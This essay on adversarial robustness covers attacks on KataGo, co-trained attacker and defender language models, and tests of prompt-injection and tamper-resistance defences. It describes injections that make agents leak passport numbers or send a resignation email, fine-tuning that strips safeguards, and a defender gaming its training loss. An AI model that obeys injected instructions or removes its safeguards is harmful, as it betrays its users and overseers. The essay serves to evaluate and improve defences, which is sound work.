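A program that learns a game by playing itself is its own co-trained adversary. KataGo, the strongest freely available program for the board game Go, learned this way. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits per move, the unit for the amount of search.

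Self-play can leave a program exploitable, although there were good reasons to expect it to make the program robust. Every game is an attack by an opponent of equal strength, and idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real training may not converge, as with Alice and Eve. The two sides also have the same blind spots. If KataGo misjudges some kind of position, its opponent misjudges it too and doesn't try to bring it about, so neither side loses games because of the mistake and training doesn't correct it.

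In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained a new attacker network from random weights solely to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to its weights. It was trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones with more search.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

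Repeating the attack on the patched program produced an entirely different strategy. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
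| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Training this cyclic attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, so it wins against KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw rather than through general skill. The strategy was simple enough that one of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. People had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses.

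In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions partway through a cyclic attack. By May 2023, the retrained program had won all 50 games in one test against the original attacker, using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the same attack.

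### Three defences against new attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of making such programs robust. They examined later KataGo networks, which had trained on many more cyclic positions. They also ran nine rounds of adversarial training of their own, and built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's. All three defences lost to newly trained attackers:

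| Defence | Attack | Visits per move for the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
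| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attacker needed only 6% of the computing power used to train the defender. More search helped KataGo against some attacks. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the second row falls to 27% at 65,536 visits.

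The nine rounds are the closest parallel to Alice and Eve's training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that attacker. The attacker then trained against the frozen defender. With moderate search, defenders won more than 95% of games against the attackers they had trained against.

In rounds five, six and eight, the attacker did poorly against the defender it had trained to beat, which made those three defenders look robust. But the final attacker, which trained for longer, beat every earlier defender, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier attackers had become stuck during training and that their opponents were no more robust than the final defender.

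That final defender had beaten every earlier attacker, but lost 42% of its games to the last one, which had used 26% as much computing power. Another attacker, which had no access to the intermediate defenders, learned a new variant of the cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Human players find all these variants about equally easy to defend against, but a defender trained on some of them did not reliably handle the next.

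A network that corrects errors in quantum computers showed a similar pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker to find the network's weak points and then trained the network on the attacks. Successful attacks on the main weak point fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. But a new attacker trained from scratch found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

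The vision transformer was a test of whether KataGo is vulnerable because its type of network judges a group of stones by local patterns and so fails on large rings. The new program had the same weakness. It even lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits to the original cyclic attacker, which had never encountered it. Because this largely rules out the network type as the cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one. *ResTNet* (2024) reports more success with a network that mixes KataGo's type of layers with transformer layers, which significantly reduced the cyclic attacker's success rate from 70.44%. But that result concerns an existing attacker, and the retrained KataGo had also resisted an existing attacker before a new one beat it.

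The defences did make attackers harder to train. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days of training, and still won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original cyclic attacker had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo with that much search. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually produce a robust Go program. The main obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power in their nine rounds as training the defenders did.

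## Red-teaming and adversarial training of language models

Finding the attacks took the most resources in making Go programs robust, and developers of language models now automate that part too. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for a user, and the model follows them instead of the user's instructions.

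Developers have usually alternated between collecting successful attacks on a finished model and retraining the model to resist them. Some now train an attacker model together with the defended one, which recreates the game between Eve and Alice.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to trick the defender, which answers the rewritten version. A separate judge model labels the exchange, and training rewards the defender for safe answers and the attacker for unsafe ones. Training also rewards the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

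Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealized version of this game, every prompt gets a safe answer at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The reward is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, and the defender tries to raise the average reward while the attacker tries to lower it. If some prompt still got an unsafe answer at equilibrium, the attacker could hold the average to −1 by always sending that prompt, so the equilibrium average would have to be −1. But the defender could then gain by refusing every request, which would earn at least 0, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

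Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and alternating training often fails to reach one even in much simpler games. In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the judge model. The real training also adds rewards that the idealized game lacks. Liu and colleagues interpret these rewards as limits on the strategies each side may use, and write that the guarantee still applies unchanged. However, one of their example limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, which rules out the defender the proof relies on, one that refuses everything. A repaired proof would need some other defender that is always safe.

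During training, the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that training was heading towards the safe region their theorem describes. They also tested the finished models against three existing automated attacks from outside the training loop. The table gives the attacks' success rates before and after self-play training for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model:

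| Model size (parameters) | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| 7 billion | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| 14 billion | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Self-play made every model harder to attack, but X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, still succeeded most of the time. None of the three attacks was designed to beat this defence, so an attacker who studied it might do better.

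A defender's training score means little by itself. Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of attacks. These defenders quickly became almost perfectly harmless in training, where they refused harmful requests more reliably than the self-play defenders did. But on a separate set of disguised harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on fixed attacks gave harmful answers 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the self-play version and 74.2% for the original model.

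The self-play attacker was also more varied than an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. But its attacks were still only about as varied as if it had used 4.6 tactics equally often, out of a catalogue of 35 known tactics, so it rarely tried most of them. The attacker also shares all its weights with the defender, so the two may well have the same blind spots, as KataGo and its training opponent did.

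### The attacker behind ChatGPT's browser

OpenAI has used a similar method on Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections that work against this browsing agent. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist them, concentrating on the attacks that still worked, and released the new version to all users.

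This attacker has far better access than Eve. Before settling on an attack, it can try a draft in a simulator and see everything the browsing agent would do, including reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders. It found attacks that unfold over tens or hundreds of steps, and strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

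These discoveries are good evidence that the old version of the agent was vulnerable, because each one is a working attack. The announcement contains much less evidence about the new version, with no success rates from before or after the update and no results from attackers outside the company. Fortune (2025) reported successful injections by outsiders in October 2025, but these were against the earlier version of Atlas. OpenAI does not claim to have solved prompt injection and thinks it is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

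### Gemini against old and new attacks

Google DeepMind published the figures for Gemini that are missing for Atlas. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which an attacker plants text in an email or a calendar event. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the user's private information, such as a passport number, to a place the attacker can read. The attacker cannot see the user's conversation, so the same text has to work across many conversations.

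For Gemini 2.5, the company added successful attacks paired with safe responses to the training data. Shi and colleagues first tested the new model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks that they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They then ran three automated attacks again, this time letting each one search for text that worked on Gemini 2.5. The table shows success rates at stealing a passport number:

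| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Success fell by about 47 percentage points on average across the six pairs. But for an attacker who chooses whichever method works best, it fell by 46 points for email and only 5 for the calendar. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference.

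These tests resemble retraining Eve, since the same three methods had helped produce the attacks in the training data. An unfamiliar method might do even better. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that any protection against unknown attacks cannot be quantified. They also write that without the new attacks they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

An attack developed against the defended model can also make the defence look too strong. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences, such as filters and added warnings, on Gemini 2.0 with each of the three attacks. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the attack developed against the defended model did at least as well as the one developed against the undefended model. In the other eight it did worse, although it was developed with more relevant information. The researchers suspect that some defences disrupt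 the attacker's search without removing the weakness, as gradient masking does in image classifiers.

### Twelve defences and five hundred people

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did a larger re-examination of the same kind, testing twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work from four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search, and attacks written by people. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand.

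| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that the attacker does not know about | MELON | 95% |
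| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Earlier fixed attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break some of the same defences. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in 100%. The program's failure in the remaining cases was therefore not evidence of safety. Because this compares one program with a crowd, it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program.

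Supporters of co-training could object that most of these defences never faced an attacker that adapted during training, and Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They attribute the failure of the three trained defences to fixed or weak training attacks, and contrast these with image defences that recompute the attack during training. Their results are therefore little direct evidence about self-play or Atlas. Data Sentinel is a closer test, because its designers trained its detector with a min-max objective to catch attacks that adapt to it, and reported that it missed almost none. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning still got past it every time, and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

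### Training against simulated tampering

The closest match to a co-trained Eve comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on data of their choice, and a few steps are often enough to remove its safeguards. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR that trains a model to resist this. After adding an ordinary safeguard, they repeat the following steps 750 times:

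1. Simulate attackers who fine-tune the current model for 64 steps to recover the knowledge it is supposed to withhold.
2. Measure how far each simulated attacker got.
3. Adjust the original weights so that such attackers would get less far, while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

The loss has the same two parts as Alice and Bob's:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

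$\theta$ is the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack. The first term rewards the attackers' failure, as the term for Eve's error does, and the second preserves usefulness, as Bob's loss does. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between them. Unlike Eve, each simulated attacker starts afresh from the current weights, so it doesn't lag behind the model, but it is limited to 64 steps.

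In early experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the defender for raising the attacker's loss. The defender satisfied this objective by making the loss explode in the first few steps while leaving it low in the later ones. After the researchers switched to rewarding uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions, the simulated attackers made little progress at any point.

They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, against the finished models and tested the results on multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%.

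| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

No earlier method came close on biosecurity, where attacks on them recovered more than 60% on average. But an average is a poor measure of safety when the attacker can choose the attack. The new method's biosecurity average would be about the same if four of the 26 attacks had recovered everything and the other 22 nothing. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied and was weaker against some attacks unlike those in training. They had also added some of the 26 attacks because those attacks broke earlier versions of the method, so the test was not fully independent of the design.

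### The same attacks, run five times

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on the published biosecurity model, using the original code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training data. In the original results, two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the new runs, the best of the five exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the undefended model.

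The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so nothing suggests that they were wrong, but they did not measure what an attacker could achieve by trying again. An attack that works in one run out of five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten runs. Similarly, the best of five new Eves read much more of the text encrypted by Abadi and Andersen's ciphers than the co-trained Eve did.

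Qi and colleagues also examined why some runs failed. The attacker's loss had spiked in the first few steps, which resembled the shortcut that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to prevent. Small changes to the training settings avoided most of the spike and made the attack succeed consistently. Much of the measured resistance was therefore an obstacle at the start of fine-tuning, and the knowledge was still available to an attacker who got past it.

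Qi and colleagues found that knowledge in an earlier version of the model without fine-tuning it. When they put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%. A newer version fixed this, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. On one test of other harmful requests, it complied with 18.8% instead of 4.3%. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured general ability mainly with multiple-choice questions, on which the loss was much smaller.

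Like TAR, RepNoise failed such a test when Qi and colleagues re-examined it. RepNoise tries to remove harmful information by pushing a model's internal representation of it towards random noise. At two of the learning rates they tested, the most effective of five attacks made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

### Later tests of tamper resistance

To make these tests more systematic, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. Hossain and colleagues rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. The most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74. Five of the models had special defences, including TAR, and were the versions released by the designers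 of those defences.

One review found that papers on tamper resistance often report safeguards withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps in their designers' tests, but the best result under outside testing was only several hundred. *TamperTest* takes measurements throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which should make it easier to see when a safeguard fails.

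Other attackers don't fine-tune the model at all. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained models with TAR and with SEAM, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. They then applied two cheap, well-known attacks of a different kind. The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers on one benchmark:

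| Safeguard | No attack | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 28% |

TAR held up much better than the others, although its training had not included attacks of this kind. But on another benchmark, the same attacks succeeded against TAR 62% of the time. Kuo and colleagues explain that these safeguards fail because they suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because someone running a model on their own computer may not need to change its weights.

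Kuo and colleagues responded by adding one of the new attacks to the training, which lowered the attacks' success rates by 10% to 20%. The model has then trained against one more attack, but it remains untested against the next unfamiliar one. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters the data used for a model's initial training to reduce the dangerous knowledge that an attack could recover.

### How far the comparison with ciphers goes

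In all these systems, the defender trains against some version of its own test, so it can pass by hiding a weakness, as Alice and Bob can. The early version of TAR did this. But language models differ from ciphers in ways that affect what a failed attack means.

A language model has no obvious equivalent of Alice and Bob's secret key. It receives the user's instructions and the attacker's text in the same input, and current models do not reliably tell the two apart. MELON and Data Sentinel try to supply a secret by hiding part of their checking procedure. Attackers succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when they knew nothing about the procedure and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked, so hiding it added little protection. If the model's weights are open, the attacker has the entire model, including any secret stored in it.

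Failure is also harder to define for a language model than for a cipher. People disagree about which answers are harmful, and researchers usually leave the decision to another model. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these judge models too, and an attacker trained on a judge's scores may learn to exploit its mistakes. Liu and colleagues addressed this concern by training one model with a different judge and scoring some outside attacks with other judges, and safety still improved. The problem is smaller when harm has a concrete form, as in the Gemini tests, where a program only had to check whether the passport number had reached the attacker.

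Ciphers and hosted models also differ in how much a later fix helps. If Eve records a ciphertext today and someone breaks the cipher next year, she can read the old message, and no later improvement to the cipher will prevent that. A company that runs its own model can update it as soon as it discovers an attack, which limits later harm but does not undo earlier harm. OpenAI's plan for Atlas depends on finding and fixing attacks quickly. Developers of open-weight models cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded. Tamper-resistant safeguards are again the closest to ciphers, and an overconfident test before release would do the most harm in their case.

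### The value of making attacks harder

Defenders can fairly say that proof is the wrong standard. Locks and spam filters are useful although people get past them. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, and aims to make attacks steadily more difficult and costly. Tech Digest reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has similarly advised organizations to reduce the impact of prompt injection because they may never be able to prevent it completely.

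The Gemini results suggest how much partial protection can help. Adding a warning to the prompt of the adversarially trained model cut the success rate of the best calendar attack from 94.6% to 6.2%. At that rate, an attacker would have to reach about 15 times as many people to get the same number of passport numbers, which costs more and is easier to notice. Adversarial training contributed, since the same warning left a 10.8% success rate on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably fits their simple test too closely, and that some users want their assistant to share private information with people they trust. They recommend several layers of protection, including controls outside the model.

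The argument is weaker when the result of an attack can be reused. A successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to develop and worked across many conversations. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can share the altered copy, so nobody else has to repeat the work. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence that can be broken with a day of computation on ordinary graphics processors does not offer the kind of hardness that cryptography relies on. Each extra bit in a good cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key, but none of the training methods discussed here has a comparable rule.

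A claim that a defense makes attacks harder to find also needs a measurement of the effort required to find them. In the Gemini tests, TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best attack on the new model in both settings, fewer than the 2,700 and 4,320 it had needed on the old one. Those attacks succeeded less often, so the figures do not show that the new model was easier to break, but they also give no sign that the search took more effort. Qi and colleagues point to the ratings for safes as a better example to follow. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover longer attacks or other tools, and a buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

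## Evidence that carries more weight

A test of a learned system can be as specific as a safe's burglary rating if the system has stopped changing and the testers want their attacks to succeed.

### Testing a frozen system

Each step in this sequence exposes a failure that a co-trained adversary can miss:

1. Train new attackers from random weights until they stop improving. This exposes leaks that the co-trained adversary missed because its target kept moving.
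2. Give the attackers more weights, data and computing time, and plot their success against each. This exposes attackers that were too small or stopped too soon.
3. Change the goal from reconstructing the message to telling which of two messages Alice encrypted. This exposes relations between bits that a reconstruction loss ignores.
4. Widen the attackers' access to chosen messages, reused keys and the system's weights. This exposes a system that survived only because its attackers had too little to work with.
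5. Bring in methods and people that had no part in the training. This exposes blind spots that the defender shares with its training opponent.
6. Report the strongest attack and its cost, not the average. This exposes a system that resists most attackers but falls to one.

Whether an attack succeeds can depend on how much computing time it gets. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the source code of real cryptographic schemes and asked for working attacks. Of 49 schemes with known practical breaks, Claude Mythos 5 broke 42 with two hours per scheme and 47 with sixteen. On harder tasks that it solved only with the longer limit, it had usually found the weakness within two hours but run out of time to exploit it. Attacks that keep failing as computing time increases are more reassuring than a single failure, but they would probably also miss a leak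 such as the hidden XOR of 32 ciphertext bits at any practical scale.

Attackers can also fail by choosing a harder goal than they need. On three schemes, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to recover the key or win the hardest game available, while other models simply forged a message. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports a similar shortcut against 1,024-bit RSA. *NeuralCPA* provides neural networks for the two-message goal and tests them on nine families of block ciphers, including AES.

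Two-message tests need many trials. Fluri and colleagues accept an attack only if it wins at least 17 of 20 games, which random guessing would do about once in 800 attempts. This rule works well for attacks that almost always win, but it misses weaker ones. Cryptographers would consider a cipher broken if an attacker could guess right 60% of the time, yet that attacker would pass the test only 1.6% of the time.

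Reporting only the strongest of many attacks can overstate its success, because the best of a hundred attackers guessing at random will look better than chance. The tester should choose the best attacker on one set of messages and measure it on another.

### Applying the sequence to a 16-bit cipher

Suppose a cipher has the design described in *Learning to protect communications with adversarial neural cryptography*, with 16-bit messages and keys and a fresh key for each message. Training ends with Eve getting 7.9 of 16 bits wrong. The results below are invented:

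| Test | What a successful attack would justify | What failure would justify |
|---|---|---|
| New Eves of the same design | If the best gets 6.5 bits wrong, the cipher leaks at least 0.4 bits per message | The co-trained Eve's lag probably did not hide a leak that this design can easily learn |
| Eves up to 1,000 times larger | If errors keep falling with size, the true leak is probably larger than any measured so far | Still larger Eves of this kind are unlikely to help |
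| Two-message test with a million trials | 51% accuracy proves a leak, even if every Eve gets half the bits wrong | These attackers' accuracy is below about 50.2% |
| Chosen messages under a reused key | The claim must be limited to one message per key | Failure would point to a faulty test, because Alice is deterministic |
| Outside experts with Alice's weights | The method and its cost set an upper limit on the cipher's strength | These experts found nothing with the time and methods they report |

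If five new Eves got 7.9, 7.9, 7.8, 7.9 and 6.5 bits wrong, the average of 7.6 would look fairly harmless. The designer should confirm the 6.5 on new messages and report that instead of the average.

If every attack on single messages failed, the designer could claim that the listed attackers, with the stated computing power, could not read messages sent under fresh keys. At this size, though, the designer can do better by running Alice on all 4.3 billion message-key pairs. For any two messages, the advantage of the best possible attacker is then

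$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_C \left|\Pr[C \mid M_0] - \Pr[C \mid M_1]\right|$$

where the sum covers all ciphertexts. The best attacker always names the message more likely to have produced the ciphertext, and the formula measures how often that helps. It gives 0 for every pair of messages if the cipher is perfectly secret, and 1 for every pair if each ciphertext fits only one message, even if all the Eves failed.

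For 64-bit messages and keys, nobody can run this calculation, so the designer needs either a mathematical argument or evidence from attacks.

### Proofs, reductions and certificates

An information-theoretic proof, like the one for the one-time pad, covers every attacker without anyone having to train one, but only when the proof's conditions hold. The proof for linear erasure similarly covers every linear predictor.

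For a cipher with a short key, the support can come from a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the cipher could also solve a problem that people believe to be hard. Suppose Alice XORs each message with the output of a pseudorandom generator, and an attacker has advantage $a$ in the two-message test. A program can use that attacker to test whether a string $R$ came from the generator or is truly random:

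1. Pick one of the attacker's two messages by a coin flip and XOR it with $R$.
2. Give the result to the attacker.
3. Answer "generator" if the attacker identifies the message, and "random" otherwise.

The attacker is right half the time if $R$ is random, because the cipher is then a one-time pad, and with probability $(1+a)/2$ if $R$ came from the generator. The probability that the program outputs "generator" is therefore $a/2$ higher when $R$ came from the generator than when it is random. If no efficient program can achieve a difference above $\varepsilon$, then $a$ is at most $2\varepsilon$ for every efficient attacker.

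The designer still has to trust the generator, and the underlying problem may turn out to be easier than expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, mentions new attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The attacks run slightly faster than exponential time and target structured lattices, the regular high-dimensional grids of points that underlie several new encryption standards.

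A proof can also contain a mistake. KINDI was a candidate in a NIST competition for encryption that resists quantum computers. To save computation, its designers omitted a standard check in which the receiver re-encrypts the decrypted message and compares the result with what arrived. They justified the omission with a lemma that only one ciphertext could decrypt to a given key. Fluri and colleagues report that Mythos 5 found that the lemma is false, since slightly altered ciphertexts can give the same key. The model recovered the secret key by observing how the receiver reacted to such ciphertexts.

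Image classifiers can have a certificate, a guarantee that no change within a stated limit will alter the answer. Randomized smoothing provides one for almost any classifier. The designer adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the class with the most votes. If that class wins a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

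can alter the result. A change's length is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the colour values. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

The formula works because a small change to the image produces a new cloud of noisy copies that largely overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a change of length $r$ reduces the winner's share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r < R$. The designer replaces $p$ with a lower bound estimated from a sample, so the certificate has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

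With colour values between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the limit is about 0.58. The usual CIFAR-10 attack can change all 3,072 colour values by 8 levels out of 255, for a total change of length about 1.74. The certificate covers 8-level changes to at most about 340 of those values, so a certified classifier could still fail the usual test.

### Secure over the real numbers, broken in floating point

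Even a correct proof may not cover the system that people run. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) built neural networks whose outputs exactly match those of a cipher such as AES when every input is 0 or 1. But the networks also accept inputs such as 0.3, for which AES has no defined output, and their responses to these inputs can reveal the key.

Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, explains that the network's output changes at a constant rate within each of many regions of input values, and that the boundaries between regions depend on the key. An attacker can therefore work out the key by nudging an input equally in both directions, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the key's length.

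Gerault and colleagues therefore proposed a transformation that protects such networks, and proved it secure for real-number inputs. Computers, however, store real numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the protected network fails to round to 0 or 1 as the proof requires. They used it to recover the AES-128 secret key in 128 chosen queries. The attack worked in all four floating-point formats they tested, including 64-bit, so higher precision does not solve the problem.

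Kim and Lee blocked the attack by forcing every finite input into the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step. It is still unknown whether the whole construction is secure in floating point. Computer-checked proofs have the same limitation, because the checker confirms only the theorem as stated. A checker could have accepted the original proof over the real numbers, and the attack would still have worked.

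Such gaps are common. In two-hour runs, the five models that Fluri and colleagues tested broke 14 schemes that had no known practical attack suitable for the first group. The models broke only two of the 14, including KINDI, through design flaws. Two others had specifications that permitted insecure implementations, and the remaining ten had bugs in their reference code.

### Does AES also rest on failed attacks?

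A defender of co-training can point out that nobody has proved AES secure either. People trust it largely because attackers have failed to break it. That is correct, but the attackers who failed against AES differ greatly from Eve:

| | Co-trained Eve | Public attackers of AES |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Alice and Bob train to make Eve fail | They attack a cipher that stopped changing before 2001 |
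| Diversity | One network design and one training method | Many people using algebra, statistics, large tables and now AI |
| Effort | Two minibatches per round | More than 25 years of research |
| Incentive | A fixed loss | A successful attack would make a researcher famous |
| Access | One ciphertext per key | The full algorithm and chosen messages under one key |

AES has also withstood substantial non-public testing by the US National Security Agency, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography. Secret tests are harder to count as evidence than public ones, because an agency that had broken AES might not disclose it.

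Public attackers' failure to break a scheme is stronger evidence of security than a co-trained adversary's failure, because public attackers often succeed. The benchmark of Fluri and colleagues includes 183 candidates from four NIST competitions, and 47 of them have known practical breaks. If AES had a weakness as easy to find as the ones in those schemes, someone would very probably have found it by now.

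Attacks on AES also show how large its safety margin is. AES-128 repeats the same scrambling operation for ten rounds, and cryptographers measure the margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks take roughly $2^{16}$ steps for five rounds, $2^{40}$ for six and $2^{100}$ for seven. These results show how far attackers have got and how quickly the work increases with each added round, while a pass against Eve gives no comparable margin.

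### Schemes that fell late

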